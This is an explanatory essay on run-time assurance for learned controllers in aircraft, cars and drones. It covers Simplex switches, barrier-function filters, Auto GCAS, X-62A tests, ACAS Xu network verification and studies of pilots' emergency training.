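Testing can't find every rare failure, so designers often add a fixed emergency response that takes over when the policy nears a safety limit. Engineers call this run-time assurance. An early account of its basic form, the Simplex design, is *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* by Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995). Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe its main parts:

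- The main controller proposes an action. It can be a neural network, any other complex program or a person.
- The backup controller has a simple response ready, such as full braking.
- The monitor checks whether the backup could still prevent harm after the proposed action.
- The switch passes the proposed action on if it could, and otherwise uses the backup's.

Engineers then have to verify only the backup, the monitor and the switch. These stay the same when developers retrain the policy, so engineers don't have to verify them again. Crenshaw (2008) says the combination keeps the safety of one algorithm and gains the features of another. Testing the policy alone would take far longer. For example, commercial aviation requires some failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours, and by the $3/n$ rule, showing this through testing would take about 3 billion hours without a failure.

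### States from which the backup can recover

A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no brake can stop it in time. The monitor therefore has to check more than whether the car is touching something. Let $A$ be the set of acceptable states, such as those in which the car isn't touching the wall. Let $\phi_b(t; x)$ be the state that the system reaches if it starts in state $x$ and the backup runs for a time $t$. The recoverable set is

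$$R = \{x : \phi_b(t; x) \in A \ \text{for all } t \ge 0\}.$$

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the rule for the switch. If $x'$ is the predicted state one control step after the policy's action, then

$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{policy}} & \text{if } x' \in R \\ u_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the system starts in the set of recoverable states $R$, it stays there. The switch allows the policy's action only if it leads to another recoverable state, and the backup's action always leads to one. This holds however bad the policy is, provided that the predictions are right.

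Engineers can calculate $R$ in advance for simple systems. For complicated ones, the monitor can simulate the backup at every step and check that the system ends in a state known to be safe, such as at rest. Simulation is easier to set up, but small errors grow the further ahead it predicts.

### How far away a car must start braking

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the distance it needs to stop is

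$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $v$ is its speed, $a$ is its braking deceleration and $\tau$ is the delay before the brakes act. At 30 m/s with a deceleration of 8 m/s², braking takes $900/16 \approx 56$ m. Each 0.1 s of delay adds 3 m, so a car with a delay of 0.5 s needs about 71 m.

A small delay that the designer overlooked can still cause a serious crash. If the monitor triggers the brakes 56 m from the obstacle but they act 0.1 s later, the car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. The impact is this fast because a braking car would cover the last few metres of its stop slowly, giving the brakes more time per metre to reduce its speed, and the delay removes those metres.

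The delay $\tau$ includes the time for sensing, the monitor's computation and the brakes' response. It doesn't have to include the policy's inference latency, because a separate monitor can check the car at every control step while a large policy model is still computing. A fixed backup can therefore respond in time even when the policy is too slow.

### Pulling fighter jets out of dives

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out while turning at nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity). The jet dived from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under 10 seconds. An instructor in another aircraft repeatedly radioed the student to recover. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

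The system uses GPS and a stored digital map of the terrain, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. On the F-16, it works like this:

1. It predicts the path that the jet would follow if a recovery began now.
2. It compares this path with the terrain, plus a safety buffer.
3. If the path would enter the buffer, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
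4. It returns control to the pilot once the jet is going to clear the terrain.

Flying an intact aircraft into the ground causes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024) in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and estimates that it can prevent 98% of these accidents. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 13 pilots saved in 12 incidents. Both organizations helped develop the system, and whether it saved a conscious pilot can be a matter of judgment, since the pilot might have pulled up anyway. The system's role is much clearer when the pilot has passed out, as in 2016 and in the trainee's survival that Thuloweit describes in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS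 survivor*.

Pilots also fly low on purpose, so a system that pulled up early would constantly interrupt them. The designers considered a recovery a nuisance if it began before an alert pilot would have acted. In a 1995 study, pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds and angles, and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers then measured the "time available", or how much longer a recovery could be delayed before the jet would just scrape the ground. Based on the study, they classed a recovery as nuisance-free if it began with less than 1.5 seconds available. In a dive losing 200 m of height a second, 1.5 seconds is only about 300 m of extra height.

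*Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) uses a stricter definition. The recovery must use the strongest maneuver allowed, and the jet's lowest point must just reach the edge of the zone it has to avoid.

The requirements also ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. For example, Auto GCAS must not activate during landing or aerial refueling, and the pilot can interrupt a recovery. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance, although it seems odd for a collision avoidance system.

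Auto GCAS contains no machine learning, as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out, and it backs up a human pilot. Its record shows that a simple backup can rescue an aircraft from a controller that nobody can fully verify. But a learned policy may fail in ways that pilots don't, such as steering back toward the ground after every recovery.

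### Safeguards for learned controllers on the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test experimental flight controllers. The Air Force and the defense research agency DARPA began flying it with learned controllers in December 2022. In September 2023, it flew practice dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human.

*US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (Defense News, 2024) reports that the learned controllers beat human pilots all five times in earlier simulations, but had not yet been trained to follow safety rules, including limits that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* (Air & Space Forces Magazine) reports that the developers added structural limits before the live dogfights. DARPA (2023) said the first flights had no major problems but differed somewhat from the simulations.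 That difference is a good reason to have safeguards that don't depend on the training.

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System*, planned several layers of protection for a hypothetical test on the X-62A or a Learjet. In it, a neural network would fly one aircraft into formation with another:

- A safety filter would adjust the network's commands to avoid a collision and keep the aircraft inside a set area.
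- The aircraft would stay within a restricted part of its normal range of flight, which leaves room for a recovery.
- If it left that range, automatic "safety trips" would turn off both the network and the filter and restore the aircraft's ordinary controls.
- A safety pilot on board could take over at any time.

The restricted range and the safety trips are standard features of both aircraft. The trips also back up the filter, since they would still work if it failed.

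The dogfights also had safety pilots who could disengage the learned controller. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team made 21 test flights. The team started with defensive maneuvers and worked up to nose-to-nose encounters, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. The pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights.

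This is encouraging, but 21 flights is a small sample. Even if all of them had been dogfights, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of needing the switch would be about 13% per flight. Because nobody needed the switch, the dogfights also provide almost no evidence about how well a pilot could rescue the aircraft from a learned controller at close range.

### Changing an action as little as possible

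A Simplex switch replaces the policy's action completely, so a car that was holding its speed suddenly brakes as hard as it can. A safety filter instead picks the allowed action closest to the one the policy proposed. A common way to define "allowed" uses a function $h(x)$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The action $u$ has to satisfy the control barrier inequality,

$$\dot h(x, u) + \alpha h(x) \ge 0.$$

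Here $\dot h$ is how fast the safety margin $h$ changes under the action, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The larger the margin, the faster it is allowed to shrink. At the edge, where $h = 0$, the margin is not allowed to shrink at all, so the system can't cross the edge.

Take the car approaching an obstacle again, ignoring the delay $\tau$. The car can stop in time if $2ad$ is at least $v^2$, so let $h = 2ad - v^2$. If $u$ is the car's acceleration, then $\dot h = -2v(a + u)$, and the inequality becomes

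$$u \le -a + \frac{\alpha\,(2ad - v^2)}{2v}.$$

Suppose the policy commands a steady 30 m/s, the brakes can slow the car at up to 8 m/s², and $\alpha$ is 0.5 per second. The filter starts braking when the obstacle is about 116 m away. If the car is still doing 30 m/s at 100 m, the filter makes it brake at 2.2 m/s². At 56 m, a car still at that speed would need the full 8 m/s², but the filter will have slowed it long before then. With $\alpha = 2$, the filter starts braking at 71 m and does so more abruptly, so the designer has to weigh the disruption of earlier intervention against the harder braking that comes with a later one.

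Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a related method on the X-62A in September 2024. Their program, Guardrails, predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn, and takes $h$ as the smallest safety margin along that path. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta h}.$$

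With $\beta h = 2$, the pilot still supplies about 86% of the command. When $h$ reaches zero, the backup has full control.

A human pilot flew 14 test scenarios and tried to break limits on altitude, location and g-force. Guardrails kept the aircraft within the altitude and location limits. The g-force went over its limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft's response was more complicated than the program's simple model of it.

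These tests didn't include a learned controller. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a barrier filter kept a neural network controller within its limits in an X-62A simulation, after the researchers tuned its settings. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) reports that even partly trained policies became usable in simulation when combined with a conventional controller and a safety filter.

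### When the backup has the same blind spot

A braking rule works only if something detects the obstacle. If the monitor relies on the same learned detector as the policy, and the detector misses a pedestrian, neither brakes. A rule against entering construction zones wouldn't have helped Waymo's cars if they didn't recognize the zones.

Designers can give the monitor its own source of information. Auto GCAS uses GPS and a stored map, so it doesn't depend on what the pilot sees. Suppose a car's camera system misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and a separate radar misses one in 100. If the misses are independent, both miss one pedestrian in 100,000. But the misses may not be independent, since a pedestrian behind a parked van is hidden from both. A stored map wouldn't help either, because it doesn't show pedestrians.

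The backup can also do harm if its data are wrong. If the navigation system fails, Auto GCAS could roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues suggest checking that every component is sending signals and that its readings are plausible. Auto GCAS must not start a recovery if a system it depends on has failed, so a failure leaves the pilot unprotected until someone fixes it.

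### When the recovery doesn't go as predicted

The recoverable set is only as accurate as the model used to compute it. If the monitor assumes the car can brake at 8 m/s² but a wet road limits it to 4 m/s², stopping from 30 m/s takes 112 m instead of 56 m. A car that starts braking 56 m from an obstacle then hits it at about 21 m/s.

The usual solution is to have the monitor check that the backup would succeed across a range of conditions, based on an assumed bound on the error in its model. For the car, this means starting to brake at 112 m even when the road is dry. The guarantee still fails if conditions are worse than the bound allows, as they might be on ice.

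### When people turn the backup off

Larger safety margins also mean more unnecessary interventions. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up by Auto GCAS would probably make pilots turn it off, and they would then lose its protection in a real dive.

Besides making the system wait until the last 1.5 seconds, the designers gave pilots a normal mode and one with smaller buffers for low flying. Pilots who can reduce the buffers for one flight have less reason to turn the system off altogether. The designers also included an off switch, which made pilots trust the system more.

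Designers can make an elevator door very sensitive because reopening it when nobody is in the way wastes only a few seconds. But the learned runtime monitors that raised alarms in a third of successful attempts would be far too sensitive to use as the trigger for a 5 g pull-up.

### When control keeps switching back and forth

If the switch returns control to the policy as soon as the car is back in the recoverable set, and the policy immediately accelerates toward the obstacle again, the car alternates between full braking and acceleration. This is uncomfortable for passengers and can wear out the machinery.

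One remedy is latching, in which the backup keeps control until a separate condition is met. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its maneuver until the jet is on a collision-free path. Designers can also require a larger margin for returning control than for taking it away, or use a safety filter to make the transition gradual.

Gradual methods can be unstable too. When the X-62A's pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down as the mix of pilot and backup control shifted. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bouncing by giving the backup more control near the limit, but they wanted the pilot to keep some authority there.

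Returning control to a learned policy after an emergency response may be dangerous. After an emergency stop, a car may be standing at an angle across two lanes, which is probably rare in the policy's training data. Designers can instead let a simpler, verified controller finish the trip, with some loss of performance.

### When stopping is dangerous

An airplane can't stop in midair, and a car that stops in a freeway lane may get hit from behind. The backup therefore has to end in a state that is safe for that vehicle, such as circling in clear airspace for an airplane or a safe orbit for a spacecraft. A car could pull onto the shoulder, but then the monitor has to check that the car can still reach the shoulder, which is harder than checking a braking distance.

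Having several backup maneuvers gives the system more ways to escape danger. The Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System, which keeps fighter jets from hitting each other, evaluates nine. But two backups can conflict, for example if pulling up from the ground would put the jet in another aircraft's path. Some designs deal with the most urgent danger first, which is simple to verify but may break another limit. The Air Force's combined ground and air system searches for a maneuver that avoids both collisions, but it costs more to develop.

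A backup that prevents every collision can still leave a vehicle unable to do its job, as happened when robotaxis stopped at dark intersections during San Francisco's power cut. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that existing methods mainly check for immediate dangers, such as collisions or leaving the road. It proposes also checking whether a command would still let the car reach its checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and keep within its remaining budget.

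## How drilled responses compare with learned behaviour

A drilled response can also do a job on its own instead of backing up a learned policy. Designers who have to choose between the two compare them on several criteria:

- Response time is the delay between the first sign of a problem and the action. A rule takes microseconds to check, but so does a very small neural network. Rules are much faster only than large models and systems that plan.
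- Range is the variety of situations that the response can handle.
- Performance at the limit is how well the system does when the machine has no power or grip to spare.
- Predictability is how easily someone can work out in advance what the system will do.
- Ease of verification is how much work it takes to show that the system meets a requirement in every situation, including untested ones.
- The cost of a wrong activation is the harm done when the system responds to a danger that isn't there.

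The cost of a wrong activation determines how sure the system should be before it acts. Let $C_{\text{false}}$ be the harm from a needless emergency stop, $C_{\text{miss}}$ the harm from a collision that braking would have prevented, and $p$ the probability that such a collision is coming. Braking is worthwhile if $p\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, or

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

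If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake whenever the probability of a collision is above 0.1%. If performing a maneuver needlessly is a tenth as bad as the accident it is meant to prevent, the threshold is about 9%.

### Following a planned path or heading for the next gate

In drone racing, a drone flies through a series of gates as fast as it can. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of controlling the same drone on the same track.

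Trajectory tracking was the method closest to a drill. A program spends hours calculating the fastest path, with a time for each point on it, and a controller then steers the drone to follow that schedule. Contouring control also follows a path calculated in advance, but it sets the timing during the flight. Both are forms of optimal control, which calculates commands from a mathematical model of the drone. Neither is as rigid as a braking rule, because the controllers keep correcting errors.

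The third method was reinforcement learning without a planned path. At each step, the policy received the reward

$$r_k = \lVert g - p_{k-1} \rVert - \lVert g - p_k \rVert - b\,\lVert \omega_k \rVert,$$

where $g$ is the center of the next gate, $p_k$ is the drone's position, $\omega_k$ is how fast it is rotating and $b$ is 0.01. The policy therefore gained reward for getting closer to the gate. It also lost 10 points for a crash and gained 10 for finishing.

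Song and colleagues tested all three methods in the simple simulation used to design them, in a more realistic simulation and on a real drone:

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | 4.92 s, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulation | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

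Trajectory tracking had the fastest laps in the simple simulation, but its path used all of the drone's power, which left none for correcting errors. The real drone crashed immediately after launch when flown with this method.

A planned path can be reliable if it is slower. In earlier work on the same track, researchers planned a path using less thrust than the drone could deliver. The drone completed every lap, averaging 6.12 seconds. That is 14% slower than the learned policy, which failed 15% of the time. If each failure takes up more than about 4 seconds, including the time to reset the drone, the drone completes more laps per hour on the slower path.

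Song and colleagues then investigated why reinforcement learning did better. They first trained a policy to follow the planned path, scoring it the same way as the optimal controller. It followed the path less closely than the controller did, and both failed in the realistic simulation. When they used the same learning algorithm with the gate reward, the policy passed every gate in that simulation, even though they hadn't varied the drone's properties in training.

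"Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing: Optimal Control versus Reinforcement Learning" concludes that reinforcement learning won because it "optimizes a better objective", not because it is a better optimizer. After a gust of wind, a drone following a timed path is steered towards a point it may no longer be able to reach. The learned policy, which is trained to fly through gates, steers the drone to the next gate from wherever it is. This suggests that the scheduled drone does worse because its path is fixed in advance. A planner that could recalculate the whole path at every step might do as well as the learned policy, but the full calculation takes far too long to do in flight.

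In June 2022, the learned policy also beat three champion human pilots, who had practised on the track for a week. However, the policy had lower latency than the pilots, and a motion-capture system in the arena gave it almost perfect information about its position. The races therefore showed that the policy could control a drone extremely well, but not that it could race using its own sensors.

### Racing with a single camera

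The drone in *On Your Own* (2025) beat professional pilots in an arena with a motion-capture system, but was only competitive with a champion in an arena without one.

A drone competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 banned external tracking. The organizers supplied drones that each had one camera and motion sensors, and the teams wrote the software. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, which used a small neural network to send commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. The system was only partly learned, because it estimated its position by combining a network that finds gates with a physical model of the drone.

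Each race against a human was two laps through 11 gates. The drone beat three human world champions in a row, finishing the first two races in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds. Its opponents in those races recorded no finishing time, and neither the drone nor its opponent recorded one in the final. The fastest human time in the knockout rounds was 19.14 seconds. The drone was clearly faster, but three races provide little evidence of how reliable it was.

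Bahnam and colleagues trained several networks and found that the faster ones were less reliable. Their most reliable network took about 23 seconds and completed 38 of 43 flights. Development or hardware problems caused most of the failures. Simulation predicted the networks' lap times well but not their crash rates, because it didn't accurately model errors in what the camera system detected.

The drone came only third in a four-drone race because it had no way of avoiding other drones. Learning made it very good at flying at top speed, but didn't prepare it for a situation its design had left out.

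Another entry, described in *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), used separate planning and control modules. It reached 43.2 km/h in the main time trial and finished on the podium in several events, while the winning team's drone reached up to 100 km/h. The teams also used different vision software, so learned control may not explain all of the difference in speed.

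### A decision table compressed into neural networks

Aircraft collision avoidance allows a closer comparison, because the learned system is meant only to reproduce the drilled responses. ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft, advises either no action or a weak or strong turn to the left or right once a second. Its designers calculated the advice in advance and stored it in a table.

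The table covers 120 million combinations of distance, angles, speeds, previous advice and time until the aircraft are at similar altitudes. For each combination, it holds scores for the five options, and the system picks the one with the best score. These 600 million numbers take up more than 2 GB, even after the designers shrank the original table by a factor of 180. Older aircraft computers have room for much less, and replacing them requires expensive certification.

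In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a neural network of only 2.4 MB to reproduce the table's scores. Small errors in the scores can change which option ranks first, so the researchers penalized such errors more heavily. This raised the network's agreement with the table's turn advice from 72–74% to 90–94%.

The network took 50 times as long as looking up the table, so they replaced it with 45 small ones. Each handles one combination of previous advice and time until the aircraft are at similar altitudes, and only one has to run at a time. The final version was slightly faster than the table. In 10 million simulated encounters, the two performed similarly:

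| Outcome | Table | 45 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | 1.47 | 1.45 |
| Encounters with an alert | 67.1% | 65.1% |
| Alerts interrupted and then resumed | 9.7% | 8.0% |
| Turn advice reversed | 2.7% | 3.1% |

The networks may have matched the table despite copying it imperfectly because their scores change smoothly between the table's points, while the table uses the scores of the nearest point.

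### What verification found in the networks

An engineer can look up any entry in the table, but a network also gives advice for all the situations between the entries. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program that can prove a rule holds in all of them by showing that no input breaks it. Each of the 300 units in one of these networks outputs either its input or zero. If the program fixes which of the two each unit outputs, the network reduces to linear equations, and the program can search them for an input that breaks the rule. There are $2^{300}$ combinations, so the program considers both cases for a unit only when it has to.

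The researchers checked ten rules. For example, they proved that 42 of the networks never advise "no action" in specified encounters with an aircraft directly ahead. One check ran out of time, and one found a case in which a network contradicted the table. Another rule failed in 35 networks, but the researchers later judged the behavior acceptable. Proving one rule for 41 networks took about 110 hours of computing.

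*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) reports 42,032 checks of a simplified system that advises aircraft to climb or descend. The checks found 3,957 counterexamples, in which the system's neural network gave advice that might make a collision unavoidable when safer advice existed. Some of these cases may be harmless because the checks used worst-case assumptions.

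Advice that is reasonable at each step can still lead to a collision. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) therefore worked backwards from near mid-air collisions to see whether an encounter that started at a safe distance could end in one. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and another aircraft that flew straight, which should have made the system's job easier.

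They usually found a failure in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster one behind it, and the networks turned it back into that path. Random simulation rarely found such cases. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced an average of 17 failures. When the altitudes were converging, the average was less than one.

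These failures don't all come from the compression. Bak and Tran tested the networks but not the original table, so the networks may have copied some of the bad advice from it. In another of their cases, a slow aircraft began turning as soon as the intruder came within the system's range and still couldn't get clear, so a perfect copy of the table might have failed too.

Some verification results have been positive. Bak and Tran proved a version of the system safe for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. This version rounds its inputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number to check. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) proves that networks for simplified versions of ACAS X are safe if the aircraft's movements stay within set bounds. Looser bounds allowed potentially unsafe encounters.

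### Keeping a list of the network's mistakes

Since the table gives the right answer at every grid point, designers can find all the mistakes the network makes at those points and store the correct answers in a list of exceptions. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this for two simplified systems in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. During flight, the program rounds the situation to the nearest grid point and checks the list first. If the point isn't listed, the program uses the network.

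The networks for horizontal turns were right at 99.65% of grid points, and the complete system took up 4.76 MiB. The networks for vertical maneuvers were right at 97.77% of grid points, and that system took up 222.83 MiB, nearly all of it for the exceptions. Both systems responded in less than 0.1 milliseconds on a desktop computer.

The memory savings are less impressive than they look. Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with at least 4 GiB for ACAS X, but their simplified systems have only about 2 million and 36 million grid points. A plain list with one byte of advice per point would take about 2 MiB and 35 MiB respectively, less than their method uses. They estimate that more compact storage could reduce the larger system to 20 MiB.

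The advantage for verification is clearer, because the combined system agrees with the table at every grid point, however poor the network is. This could satisfy several of the European aviation regulator's requirements. However, the system also reproduces any errors in the table, and the rounding determines its output between grid points. The method also needs a complete table of correct answers, which nobody has for driving a car or folding a shirt.

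### Emergency braking and learned driving

A simple emergency brake calculates the time to collision by dividing the distance to an obstacle by the closing speed, and brakes if that time is below a limit. An engineer can calculate when it will act and test it on a track. The rule needs a detector, which may be learned, but it doesn't need examples of how people drive.

End-to-end driving uses a neural network to turn sensor data directly into a path. The network can learn to steer around an obstacle, or to slow down when a ball rolls into the road before any child appears. The braking rule can't do either, and it wouldn't stop a car from entering an empty closed lane, because there's nothing to hit. But nobody can list in advance everything the network will do.

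A braking rule must be extremely selective because it runs so often. If it checks the road 20 times a second, it makes 72,000 checks an hour. Even one false alarm per million checks would cause a needless emergency stop about every 14 hours of driving. Designers can reduce false alarms by having the rule brake only when a collision is almost certain, but that is too late to prevent some crashes. A learned driving policy can respond to weaker signs of danger because slowing slightly does little harm if the danger turns out not to be real.

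Some manufacturers run learned and conventional systems together. In NVIDIA's software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a learned end-to-end system does the main driving, while a conventional one runs in parallel to add redundancy and safety limits. NVIDIA describes the learned system as the part for complex and rare situations and the conventional one as the safety-certified part. NVIDIA is selling the product, but its description matches the strengths of each approach.

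日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), an account of a Japanese industry summit, reports how NVIDIA's Matt Cragun described the two systems working together in September 2026. Each system proposes a path, and an arbitration layer evaluates both and picks one in real time. The learned system can be a model that reasons step by step, which is meant to help in situations missing from its training. The full model has 34 billion parameters, and the version for cars has about 2 billion.

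This arrangement depends heavily on the arbitration layer. Suppose that in difficult situations the learned path is wrong one time in 1,000 and the conventional path one time in 100, independently. Exactly one of them is then wrong in about 1.1% of cases. If the arbitration layer picks the wrong path in one in 10 of those cases, the car fails about 1.1 times in 1,000, slightly more often than with the learned path alone. If it picks the wrong path in one in 100 of those cases, the car fails about 0.12 times in 1,000. An emergency brake avoids some of this difficulty because it only has to detect that the current path is dangerous, not decide which of two paths is better.

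### Pilots and rehearsed emergencies

The idea of a drill comes from human training. Airline pilots, for example, rehearse emergencies so that they can respond quickly without having to work out what to do. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes a 2013 study in which Steve Casner of NASA and two colleagues tested this training on 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. The pilots faced emergencies they had practised, in both familiar and unexpected forms. They handled the familiar versions well but had more trouble with the unexpected ones. They had learned the drill together with the circumstances of the training session.

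Researchers in the Netherlands later tested whether varied practice would help. They divided 20 airline pilots into two groups of ten. Each pilot practised 14 short runs with an engine or rudder failure, about half an hour in total, in a simulator of a small twin-engine aircraft. Such an aircraft turns and rolls to one side if one engine fails.

One group of pilots knew in advance which failure was coming and repeated the same version several times. For the other group, the researchers mixed the types of failure and varied the timing, the wind and the side the fault was on. They told these pilots only that something would go wrong, and explained the fault after the first run of each pair.

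The main test combined the practised problems in a new way. The right engine gradually lost power during takeoff, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. The pilots then had to land, which they hadn't practised with these faults. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. Three in that group responded to a loss of roll control by adding power, which made the problem worse.

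This is a large difference for such a small experiment, and chance is unlikely to explain it. But the test came right after the practice, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. Varied practice also made pilots slower to identify the faults while they were learning.

The researchers also tested both groups on a different surprise, a speed indicator that slowly became inaccurate. The groups did about equally well. Varied practice evidently taught pilots to handle many forms of uneven thrust, but it didn't make them noticeably better at handling surprises in general. With only ten pilots per group, though, the test could have missed a modest benefit.

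### Old habits when time is short

A well-practised response can also get in the way when the right action changes. *The evaluation of devaluation* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues (2019) in which people learned a different movement for each of four stimuli. Some practised in a single session and others on four consecutive days. The researchers then changed the correct movement for two of the stimuli.

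People who had practised for four days made the old movement by mistake more often than those who had practised for one, but only when they had little time to prepare. With more time, the difference disappeared, so the extra practice hadn't stopped them from learning the new rule. The old response seems to have been ready sooner, so they produced it when they had to act early.

The effect of time pressure on habitual responses depends on the task. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* compares this kind of test, in which people must switch to a new movement, with one in which they must withhold a response that no longer earns anything worthwhile. When people had 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare, habitual responses were about 13 percentage points more common in the switching task than in the withholding task. As people got more time, habitual responses became less common in the switching task but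 more common in the withholding task. One possible reason is that people in a great hurry sometimes don't respond at all, which counts as correct in the withholding task.

Stress also differs from a lack of time. *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control* reports no evidence that acute stress made people rely more on habits. Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* that it's still unclear how habits and deliberate choices interact when time is short. They designed a task for 60 people in which a practised sequence of movements sometimes helped with the goal and sometimes conflicted with it.

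### How far the human results apply to machines

The habit results apply best to systems that have both a fast and a slow way of choosing. If a game program has no time to search, it plays its reflex policy's move, much as a hurried person makes the practised movement. An ordinary neural network does the same amount of computation for every input, so it has no quicker answer to give when time is short. A closer machine version of Hardwick's experiment would be to train a reasoning model on one rule, retrain it on a changed one, and check whether the old answers return when it has less time to reason.

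Varied drills help pilots for a similar reason that varied training data helps AI policies. A pilot who always practises with the same engine failing can learn which pedal to push without learning why, just as some robot policies learned an object's usual place instead of how to find it. Changing which engine fails, or where the object is, makes these shortcuts unreliable.

Varied training also has similar limits in people and machines. The pilots with varied practice had no clear advantage with the faulty speed indicator, and the robot policy that Fei and colleagues trained on varied scenes coped well with a moved camera but still usually failed from a new starting posture. Varied training may also make machines somewhat slower. Of the racing networks that Bahnam and colleagues used, the three slowest had trained with the most variation in the drone's physical properties. However, their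 rewards also differed, so the variation may not have caused the slower speeds.

People seem to need far less practice than learned policies to benefit. The pilots improved after half an hour, probably because they already understood how aircraft fly and the researchers explained each fault. A policy trained from scratch starts without that understanding and may need millions of simulated attempts, but a simulator can provide these cheaply, including crashes that no pilot could safely rehearse.

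Unlike a pilot's response, a programmed drill doesn't fade between training sessions, and surprise doesn't slow it down. But a pilot who doesn't recognize an emergency can still try to work out what's wrong, while a rule does nothing if its condition isn't met. A rule tied to the usual signs of an emergency could therefore fail even more completely than the pilots in Casner's test.

Designers can reduce this problem by tying the rule to the harm rather than its cause. Auto GCAS responds to a predicted crash, so the same pull-up works whether the pilot has passed out, become disoriented or been distracted by a target. It can predict the crash because the terrain is mapped and an F-16's path over the next few seconds is fairly predictable. This is much harder for a household robot, which would need a similarly reliable way to predict that it is about to scald someone.
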